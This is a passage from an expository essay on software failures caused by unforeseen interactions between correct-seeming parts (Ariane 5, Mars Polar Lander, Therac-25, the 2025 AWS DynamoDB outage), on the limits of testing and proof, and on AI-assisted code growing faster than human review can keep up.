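The function calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the number had peaked at, say, 10,000 on Ariane 4, it would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5.

The conversion failed in the standby unit 36.7 seconds after the ignition command. The unit reported the failure, stored the details and shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit ran the same software on the same rocket, so it did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer was designed to steer by data from the active unit. It now received diagnostic data, processed them as flight data, and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

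Shutting down is a reasonable response to a broken component when a spare is ready. If each unit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down at random during a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance that both break down is one in a million. But a spare adds almost no protection when both units run the same faulty conversion on nearly the same measurements. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed the Ariane programme's culture of considering only random hardware failures, and noted that the shutdown switched off two healthy units.

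The engineers had anticipated the overflow but did not know the conditions in which it would occur. They had looked for every operation that might cause such an error, found seven variables at risk and protected four. To limit the computer's workload, they left the other three unprotected, because they believed that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The velocity variable did have enough margin on Ariane 4.

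Checking the unit against its specification could not reveal the mistake, because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, but not on the new flight path. Engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted their technical reasons but thought it risky to assume that testing a unit alone, or using it on Ariane 4, had validated it for Ariane 5.

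Years of successful flights test software only under the conditions of those flights. Leaving working software alone is still usually good advice, since any change can introduce errors. The board recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct, the opposite of the programme's view.

### A signal with two meanings

Ariane's main computer interpreted diagnostic data as flight data. A simpler misinterpretation, of an on/off signal, probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, according to the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The spacecraft stopped transmitting as planned before it entered the Martian atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again.

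Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or they might tip the lander over, so the software read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown when any one sensor was on for two readings in a row. But the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the jolt could switch a sensor on for long enough that the software would record a touchdown.

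The software began reading the sensors well before it needed them, because a requirement based on earlier missions called for a steady load on the processor. At 40 metres, it checked the sensors, treating any that were on as broken, and then allowed the working ones to stop the engines. The jolt had happened about a minute earlier, so the sensors were off again and passed the check. However, the software had stored the false touchdown and never cleared it, so it would have stopped the engines immediately after the check. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the intended 2.4.

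The software recorded a false signal only if it covered two readings, which came 10 milliseconds apart. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never do so, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those lengths, the outcome depended on when the readings fell, and the chance of covering two rose from one in five at 12 milliseconds to three in five at 16. Engineers later tested the legs of a sister spacecraft twice at Martian temperatures, and in each test one of the three signals lasted at least 25 milliseconds. The programmers of that spacecraft removed the fault with one line of code that cleared the stored value on each pass.

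People had foreseen most of this before the launch. Engineers who tested the legs knew about the false signals. The system requirements prohibited any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height the project later changed to 40. That rule was meant partly to protect against false signals, but its text didn't mention them, and whoever turned the system requirements into software requirements left the rule out. The programmers didn't know about the signals, so they saw no need to clear the stored value or to test for the problem.

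Engineers also missed two later chances to catch the fault. According to a Spaceflight Now report, the sensors produced no signals in a full-scale test of the landing gear because a design problem had led to incorrect wiring. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but they had no concerns after receiving a description of the software from Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander. Between them, different people had completed the first three steps of forethought, but the last step failed because the rule that should have prevented the harm never reached the code.

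The explanation remains unconfirmed because the lander sent no data during its descent. The JPL Special Review Board called premature shutdown the most probable cause and thought it almost certain that at least one leg would have produced a false touchdown signal. But the board also judged six other failures plausible, including a loss of control and a landing on ground the lander could not survive. Premature shutdown also can't explain the loss of two small probes that travelled on the same spacecraft but had no such legs or engines. Neither probe reported from the surface, and the board found no probable cause.

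### A correction within eight seconds

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains how two programs running at the same time could prepare the machine for two different treatments.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a strong electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into the beam's path. For electron treatment, the turntable moved the target away, and magnets spread a much weaker beam over the treatment area. The strong beam would be extremely dangerous without the target in place.

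On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. This was a common mistake, since most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return to accept the remaining entries, which were already correct. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

One program had already read the X-ray setting and was adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for changes to the prescription during that time. However, it set the magnets one after another and checked only during the first delay, then cleared the flag that triggered the check, so it missed the operator's correction. A second program, which controlled the turntable, read the corrected setting and moved the turntable to the electron position. The machine was therefore set to X-ray strength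 with the turntable positioned for electrons, and no part of the software compared the two.

The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second, concentrated on an area about a centimetre across. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals didn't explain, and its display indicated an underdose. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed. She couldn't see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. He died five months later. A second patient in Tyler received an overdose in the same way on 11 April and died three weeks later.

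AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the first accident but did not reproduce the fault. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found it by working with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. He had to practise before he could edit quickly enough to cause it. The hospital had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident, and the operator had become faster at typing with experience. Someone new to the machine would probably have made the correction too slowly to trigger the fault.

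The last of the six overdoses, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. Before treatment, the turntable could move a mirror into the beam's path so that a light showed where the beam would fall. The software had to check that the turntable had left this position before the beam came on. A nonzero value in a variable called Class3 meant that the turntable still needed checking. To keep the value nonzero, a routine that ran repeatedly added one to Class3 on each pass. But the variable was a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. In January 1987 an operator pressed the "set" button when Class3 was zero, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. Setting Class3 to one on each pass, instead of adding one, would have avoided the problem.

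AECL's designers clearly knew that a badly placed turntable was dangerous, because they wrote a check for it. As with Ariane, they did not know all the conditions that would cause the danger. They had also removed a protection that did not depend on that knowledge. The older Therac-20 contained the same editing error, which tripped fuses and breakers at the University of Chicago whenever a new class of students started using the machine and edited the settings in unusual ways. Independent circuits monitored the beam and kept it from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for this protection.

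After the accidents, AECL added a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson and Turner describe this as an independent protection against a wide range of hardware and software faults. The circuit doesn't require anyone to predict how the danger will arise. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a review written three decades later, that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them, which may make them less independent than they appear.

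The account of the code is based on a description that AECL gave to the US Food and Drug Administration, and Leveson and Turner say that it leaves some questions unanswered. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that the accidents never had an official investigation, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and tested the software.

### Automation acting on automation

The Therac-25 failure involved a person's correction as well as two programs, but a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 began with two automated processes and no human action. AWS rents computing services to other companies. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how the two processes removed the address of a database that many other services depended on.

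Programs find an online service by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns numerical addresses. The DynamoDB database ran on a large and constantly changing set of machines, so AWS automated the updates to its DNS records. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these plans. They worked independently in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked that the plan was newer than the last one applied. Afterwards, it deleted plans that were much older than the one it had just applied.

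The failure took five steps, shown here with invented plan numbers:

1. The first Enactor confirms that plan 100 is newer than the one in force and starts applying it, but runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner continues to write plans and reaches number 150.
3. The second Enactor quickly applies plan 150 everywhere and starts deleting old plans.
4. The first Enactor finally reaches DynamoDB's main address. It doesn't repeat its check, so it replaces plan 150 with plan 100.
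5. The second Enactor's clean-up deletes plan 100 as long out of date, and the main address is left empty.

Deleting the plan in use also prevented every Enactor from applying a new one, so people had to repair the system by hand. The designers had foreseen that Enactors might interfere with each other and had written rules to keep each update consistent and to reject old plans. The check against old plans assumed that little could change between the check and the update. This was true as long as the Enactors were fast, so the failure again came from not knowing the conditions in which the code would run. AWS calls the interaction unlikely but doesn't explain what caused the delays.

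The address disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers had restored it by 2:25 a.m. The wider disruption lasted nearly 12 hours longer, until 2:20 p.m., because other automated systems also had problems. The system that managed AWS's rented servers had to renew its connection, or lease, with each physical machine every few minutes, and these leases gradually expired during the outage. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

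A safety measure then took working servers out of use. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, regularly test those servers and stop using any that fail. New servers were starting before their network settings had arrived, so healthy servers alternately failed and passed the test. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. to bring the healthy servers back. AWS's customer support page had a similar flaw. It was designed to bypass the account-checking system if that system gave no successful response. During the outage, the system returned invalid responses instead, and the page locked out legitimate customers.

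The outage affected people who had no dealings with Amazon. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the flaw before turning them on again. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove at once, which would contain the damage even if a health check failed for an unforeseen reason.

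Automated systems can also undo each other's work for years without causing an outage. Wikipedia's volunteers run programs called bots that make routine edits, such as fixing links and removing vandalism. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied reverts, edits that undo an earlier edit, over Wikipedia's first ten years. On the English edition, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human editor reverted other humans about three times. Many of the bots involved maintained links between articles in different languages. Each bot followed its own rules, and their owners had apparently not considered what would happen if those rules conflicted.

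The figure of 105 overstates the problem. Bots make far more edits than people, so they have more opportunities to revert each other. Geiger and Halfaker examined the reverts in more detail later in 2017 and found that most were routine maintenance. For example, if editors rename an article and later change the name back, one bot updates the links after the first change and another restores them after the second. A computer counts that as a revert, although both bots did what their owners wanted. Genuine conflicts were a small share of the total, and their main harm was wasted edits.

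### Specified by whom?

The telephone example and Ariane 5 are the clearest cases of correct parts making a faulty whole. The blocking program and the Ariane unit that shut itself down both did what their specifications required. The Mars Polar Lander's software met the requirements its programmers received but violated the system requirement that someone had left out of them, so whether it worked as specified depends on which set of requirements is used.

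The Therac-25 is a weaker example of harm from parts that each work as specified. Its turntable program worked correctly, but the missed edit and the overflowing counter were coding errors that a careful reader of those routines could have found. Leveson and Turner consider the case unusual for this reason, since they write that most computer-related accidents have come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions. AWS likewise calls its race condition a latent defect, but an outsider can't tell whether the programmers followed the internal specification without seeing it.

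In all of these cases, a part relied on one fact as evidence of another. The blocking program used the dialled number as evidence of where the call would end. Ariane's engineers used the old rocket's flights as evidence of how large a number could become. The lander's software treated a voltage as evidence of contact with the ground, and the Enactor treated an earlier check as proof that its plan was still new. The photobeam in the robot cell had the same weakness. In each case the evidence was reliable until another part or a new setting broke the connection between the two facts, so testing under normal conditions made the assumption look more reliable than it was.

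Engineers had already considered overflow on Ariane, false touchdowns on the lander and old plans at AWS, so these failures were not complete surprises. The engineers usually misjudged when the effect could occur, or failed to pass on what they knew. This differs from Krakovna and colleagues' suspicion that most false assumptions in task descriptions for learning systems are details that never occurred to the designer. Investigators may simply find more evidence of the risks that engineers did consider, because those risks are recorded in analyses and requirements.

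### The interactions that nobody investigates

These cases are well known because they did great damage and someone published a detailed explanation. Books and courses on software safety repeatedly discuss a small number of them, which recently grew to include Boeing's MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two crashes of the 737 MAX. Like the best-known robot deaths, these cases don't show how common such harms are or how often engineers prevent them.

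Companies and agencies also choose which failures to explain. In its *Post-Event Summaries*, AWS commits to publishing an account when a failure has a broad and significant effect on customers. A race between two programs that delays one update by a second would not qualify. Problems caught in advance leave even less of a public record. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that reviewers in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of problems and potential failures, which someone who reads only about the overflow never sees.

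But there may be more undiscovered interactions than the accidents suggest. The Therac-20's editing error went unidentified for years because the machine blew a fuse instead of injuring anyone, and a physicist looked for it only after hearing about the accidents in Tyler. Design reviews, code reviews and tests all missed another error in the Mars Polar Lander's software, which investigators found only because they reread the code while looking for the cause of the spacecraft's loss. The lander was supposed to switch to its backup receiver if it received no commands for a set time, but after landing, the software would start counting that time only once a command had arrived. If the main receiver had failed during the descent, no command could have arrived, and this code would never have made the switch. The JPL Special Review Board thought such a failure unlikely, and a separate sequence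 of commands would probably have made the switch a few days later.

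## Why checking falls behind as systems grow

A team trying to catch harmful interactions in advance can check every combination of parts in a small system, but in a large one it can check only a small fraction and has to choose which. This supports Lin and colleagues' warning about untested interactions in large programs.

### Counting the combinations

A system with 100 parts has 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 sets of three. With 200 parts, the pairs roughly quadruple to 19,900 and the sets of three increase about eightfold to 1.3 million. The number of possible configurations grows even faster, because each new on/off switch doubles it. Thirty switches allow 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, configurations. Testing them all at one per second would take about 34 years, and adding one more switch would double that to 68.

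Most of these combinations are harmless, because most parts are not connected. A program that prints invoices and one that dims the office lights can run on the same computer for years without affecting each other. An engineer who knows which parts are connected can skip nearly all the pairs, and a good design keeps the connections few. Johnson and Butler say in *Design for Validation* that reliability can be analysed accurately only if each model needs few interacting components and the ways they affect each other when they fail are simple to describe.

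A list of known connections leaves out unintended ones. The die-casting robot exchanged no signals with the steel post behind it, so a wiring diagram would not have paired them. Suppose 5 of the 4,950 pairs are dangerous and an engineer examines 990 pairs at random. On average she will find one of the five, and her chance of finding all five is about 1 in 3,000. Real engineers do better by first checking the kinds of connection that have caused trouble before, but knowing that 99.9% of pairs are safe doesn't help them identify the dangerous ones.

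### How many conditions a failure needs

These counts would be less discouraging if most dangerous combinations involved only a few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each of a large number of real failures. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* gives the example of a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its flow to less than 2.2 litres per minute. These two conditions triggered the failure regardless of the device's other settings.

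Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a large scientific data system that NASA was developing, and compared them with earlier results for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), added results for network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance program in which researchers had planted the errors. The table shows the percentage of failures that needed no more than a given number of conditions to occur.

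| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA data system | Network security | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% | – |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% | 53% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% | 74% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| 5 or fewer | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
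| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No failure in any of the six groups needed more than six conditions. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, later work on thousands of failure reports found the same limit.

Testing every pair of settings could have exposed 97% of the flaws in the medical devices, even though the devices were already on the market, where one might expect only obscure faults to remain. This is the best evidence against the view that complexity makes software failures impossible to foresee.

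One possible explanation is that decisions in programs rarely depend on many variables at once. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 decision points, the places in code that determine what a program does next, in aircraft software. About 74% depended on a single variable and 94% on no more than two, although one depended on 19. This explanation fits imperfectly, because failures in most of the six groups needed more conditions than these decisions did.

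The percentages cover only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. Of 342 recalls of medical devices with software, 109 had enough information to count the conditions. Failures that need many conditions are also less likely to appear in the data. If each condition holds independently in one run out of ten, a failure that needs two of them occurs once in 100 runs, but a failure that needs ten occurs once in ten billion. Such failures are rare, but software that runs on millions of machines has many more chances to produce them.

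The count also captures only part of an accident's complexity. Kuhn and colleagues classify the loss of Ariane 5 as a failure with one condition, a horizontal velocity higher than on earlier rockets. That correctly describes what a tester would have had to enter, but the accident also required a function that the rocket no longer needed, an identical spare and a specification without the new trajectory. A test with one unusual input would have exposed the fault, if somebody had thought to try it.

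### Covering many combinations with few tests

If failures need only a few conditions, testers can try every small combination of conditions instead of every configuration. They do this with a *covering array*, a list of tests in which every combination of a chosen size appears at least once.

Three on/off switches have eight configurations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
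|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of off and on. The saving is small here but is enormous in larger systems. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of 34 switches, which have about 17 billion configurations, yet only 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches.

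This works because each test covers many combinations at once. Thirty-four switches can be grouped in threes in 5,984 ways, and each group has eight possible settings, which makes 47,872 combinations to cover. A single test sets all 34 switches, so it covers one combination from every group, or 5,984 in total. Eight tests would be enough if they never overlapped, but some overlap is unavoidable, and the best list in NIST's example has 33 tests.

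Adding switches requires few extra tests, because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Covering larger combinations, or inputs with more values, requires far more. For 20 inputs with ten values each, covering every set of four takes at least 10,000 tests and probably about 20,000. Covering every set of six takes at least a million. Many testers test only pairs, which according to Kuhn and colleagues can miss 10% to 40% of faults or more.

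Somebody also has to work out the correct result for each test. A slightly wrong dose is harder to recognise than a crash. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls combinatorial testing "effectively exhaustive", but adds that it can't guarantee to find every defect.

Covering arrays are weakest against several of the failures in the previous section. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for real-time software and for failures that depend on a sequence of events. At Tyler, the Therac-25 operator entered an ordinary prescription, and the danger came from correcting it within eight seconds. A test that entered the same values more slowly would have passed. NIST has since developed arrays that cover different orders of events, but these might not reproduce the timing. At Yakima, the fault appeared only on every 256th pass of a routine, and no setting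 on the operator's screen corresponded to that count.

The method also covers only the conditions that somebody has listed. Most inputs, such as speeds and temperatures, have too many values to test individually, so testers divide them into ranges and try one value from each. If the highest range had stopped at Ariane 4's velocity, an array could have covered every combination and still missed the overflow. An array for the robot cell would omit the worker if the testers, like the programmers, had not thought to include him.

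### How long testing takes to rule out a rare failure

A tester who can't list every condition might instead run the system in realistic use and wait for failures. This works well for common failures, but the wait for rare ones is impractically long, as Butler and Finelli (1993) show in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

Suppose a system must fail dangerously no more than once in a billion hours, a typical order of magnitude for aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli's model, which assumes that the chance of failure stays constant over time, gives how long the system must run without failing before a tester can claim with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. The calculation has three steps.

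1. If the system fails once per billion hours on average, its chance of surviving any one hour is 1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>. Its chance of surviving *t* hours is (1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>*t*</sup>, which is very close to *e*<sup>−*t*/1,000,000,000</sup>.
2. For 95% confidence, a system that only just misses the target should have no more than a 5% chance of getting through the test by luck. So *e*<sup>−*t*/1,000,000,000</sup> must equal 0.05.
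3. Taking logarithms gives *t* = 1,000,000,000 × ln 20, or about 3 billion hours.

One unit running continuously would need about 340,000 years. Ten thousand units would need 34 years, but Butler and Finelli note that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten. A single failure during the test would raise the required testing to about 4.7 billion hours. A year of failure-free testing on one unit supports only the claim that the system fails less than once in about 2,900 hours.

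Testing faster than real time helps if the system rarely receives an input. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, the average wait for a failure at their target rate falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. But an aircraft's flight controls read ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and remove faults also takes too long. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimate that the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

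A more promising idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide, but the versions can still share a weakness, as Ariane's identical units did. If each version failed once in a million runs and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict, apparently because people find the same parts of a problem hard.

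Other researchers broadly accept the limit but disagree about how much it matters. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that engineers can claim only relatively modest reliability on scientific grounds. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

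Products in wide use can accumulate the hours quickly. A million devices running continuously reach 3 billion hours in about four months. But this means customers are doing the testing, and a software update may introduce a fault that the earlier hours could not have revealed.

If testing were the only evidence, even a ten-line program would need the same 3 billion hours, because the figure doesn't depend on complexity. But someone can read ten lines and work out what they do in every case, and doing this becomes harder as programs grow.

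### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people believe that mathematics rules out this alternative too, usually because of a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Take any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether the program ever outputs the command MOVE. Rice proved that no single method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

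Suppose such a method existed for the command MOVE. For any program P, we could build a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then outputs MOVE. The new program outputs MOVE only if P finishes, so the method would also reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing's 1936 work showed that no method can do that for every program.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular one. People often misuse it to claim that nobody can prove a program safe. In the imaginary robot cell, for example, an arm moves castings from a conveyor to a press. Instruction 4 has the arm release the casting and withdraw, and instruction 5 signals the press to close. If the controller carries out the five instructions in order, it never signals the press to close before it has signaled the arm to withdraw. This reasoning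 is a proof that holds for every casting the cell handles. It would not have protected the worker who freed the jammed casting, because it concerns only the press, and the arm struck that worker at the conveyor.

Engineers also prove properties of some critical software by using methods that sometimes return "don't know", or by writing programs in a restricted style that is easier to analyse. The theorem's claim about "every program" also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could go through them all. In practice there are too many, since a single kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8,192</sup> possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

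Rice's theorem therefore adds little to the argument that growing complexity keeps programmers from foreseeing consequences, because it applies to the set of all programs, whatever their size. The practical obstacle is the work a proof takes. Johnson and Butler argue that engineers can manage this work only if they design the system for formal methods from the beginning.

### How fast software grows

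Checking code by reading it or proving it correct takes more work as the amount of code grows. In a 2009 study of flight software complexity, NASA found that the software on its spacecraft had grown roughly tenfold every ten years. If the number of interacting parts grew in proportion, the number of possible pairs grew roughly a hundredfold over the same period.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. Its code also grew by about a quarter per year, from about 4 million lines in 2024 to 6.5 million in 2026. One company can't represent an industry, and customer-support software is very different from spacecraft software. Still, the comparison suggests that code can grow this fast with or without AI, since the NASA figures predate AI coding tools. Lines of code are also a crude measure of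 complexity, because a thousand lines that share nothing with the rest of a program add few interactions.

### When writing gets faster than review

The company's code grew at an ordinary rate, but the number of changes to it grew unusually fast. Its programmers submit each change as a *pull request*, a proposal that colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the main program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked staff to use AI tools to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

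By the end, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. They compared developers with coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.5. They regard the company as an unusually favourable case.

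The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 after. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. People commented on more pull requests than before, roughly 65 instead of 39, but the number without human comments rose from 61 to 245. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

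So far, the company has seen no sign of worse code. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that these measures miss many defects. The measures are especially weak at detecting harmful interactions, because the follow-up check covered at most 14 days. The Therac-25 in Tyler treated patients for two years before its fault injured anyone.

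An earlier study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), did find a drawback. It examined 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a program editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. To separate Cursor's effect from other changes during the same months, the study used a *difference-in-differences* design, which subtracts the change in similar projects that did not adopt the tool. For example, if output rose by 50% among adopters and 20% among similar projects, the 30-percentage-point difference would count as Cursor's effect.

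| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3%, not statistically significant |
| Lines added | +29% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% |
| Code complexity | +42% |
| Density of duplicated lines | +7%, not statistically significant |

In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. The extra warnings and complexity remained, and a further analysis indicated that they slowed later work. The complexity score estimates how hard code is for a person to understand, so a 42% rise is directly relevant to whether a reviewer can foresee what a change will do. However, neither the score nor the number of warnings measures actual failures, and some warnings are false alarms.

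Speed gains lasted at the company but disappeared in the Cursor projects. Newer AI models may explain the difference, since most of the Cursor projects had adopted the tool by March 2025. The kind of project may matter too, because half of the open-source projects had three contributors or fewer. The company's results suggest that the age of the code also matters. AI use raised output by 44% in its newer repositories but by only 12% in those from before 2022, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. He and his colleagues did not measure code complexity at the company, so nobody can tell whether it was rising there too. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers extending code written with AI help found it no harder to maintain.

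Reports from elsewhere mostly agree that human review is under strain, but they differ on how. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. At the company, AI-written pull requests needed no extra rounds but took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than even those from core members, although these contributors probably know least about what else a change might affect.

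Automated review could in principle reduce the problem, because a program can compare a change with far more of the existing code than a person can read. It now covers more of the company's pull requests than human reviewers do. But researchers have only begun to measure what it catches, and the monitoring models that Zhong and colleagues tested did worst on large software projects.

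## Why programmers' foresight falls short

Programmers misjudge even programs small enough for one team to know well. One such program, at the Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson, had only 136 classes, the units into which C++ programmers divide their code. Growth in code volume therefore can't fully explain why programmers miss harmful effects.

### Underestimating what a change touches

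Lindvall and Sandahl (1998), in *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, followed the Ericsson project for four years. While planning a release, the developers listed the classes they expected to change in order to meet the new requirements. Lindvall and Sandahl later compared the predictions with the edits the developers actually made. Jönsson and Lindvall, in *Impact Analysis*, give the counts:

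| | Predicted to change | Not predicted to change |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | 30 | 64 |
| Did not change | 0 | 42 |

The developers failed to predict 64 of the 94 classes that changed, or 68%. For some requirements, seven times as many classes changed as they had predicted.

The engineers were right about every class they named. If they had picked 30 classes at random, only about 21 would have changed, so they clearly knew the program. Their mistake was to name too few. They also didn't realise how far off they were. In a companion paper, *Traceability aspects of impact analysis in object-oriented systems* (1998), Lindvall and Sandahl report that the engineers said they were sure of the number of objects to be changed, though less sure how many hours the work would take.

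Part of the gap may have causes other than poor foresight. The developers made their predictions before the design phase and could later choose to solve a problem differently. Ericsson also used the predictions to estimate costs and choose requirements, so a short list of predicted changes made a requirement look cheap. Most edits are harmless, and the study measured how well developers trace connections through a program, which they have to do before they can judge whether a connection is dangerous.

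*Leveraging Historical Associations between Requirements and Source Code to Identify Impacted Classes* (2018) reports that the same developers found 76% of the affected classes on average, whereas the counts above give 32%. The higher figure may come from the project's other release or from averaging over requirements, but the lower one is easier to trust because Lindvall co-wrote the chapter that gives the full counts. Experienced developers on a later industrial project also did poorly when they estimated the changes needed for past bug fixes and feature requests. Tool support helped them find more of the affected code but also produced more false alarms.

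False alarms help explain why people stop early. Jönsson and Lindvall give an example of six linked parts. Each part directly affects only some of the others, but indirectly every part can affect every other. A list of all these possible effects is complete but nearly useless, like the one that kept Dennett's robot busy while the bomb ticked. Jönsson and Lindvall add that cautious predictions cover so much of a system that developers often can't believe them.

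Many programmers make a change and see what happens. For *Do Programmers do Change Impact Analysis?*, Jiang, McMillan and Santelices filmed nine professionals repairing two bugs and surveyed 35 others. The programmers looked through related code before a change and ran the program afterwards, but none used a tool designed to predict a change's effects. Running the program is a sensible check if the effect appears at once, but it would not have revealed the Therac-25's editing fault unless somebody had happened to correct a prescription within eight seconds.

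### Blind spots that programmers share

A second programmer can catch what the first one missed, unless both miss the same things. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two universities wrote separately from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

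Every program first had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program, counting any difference as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000.

If the programs failed independently, the number of shared failures would follow from these rates. A simplified version of the calculation gives every program the average rate:

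1. The chance that two particular programs both fail on the same input is 0.0007 × 0.0007, or about one in two million.
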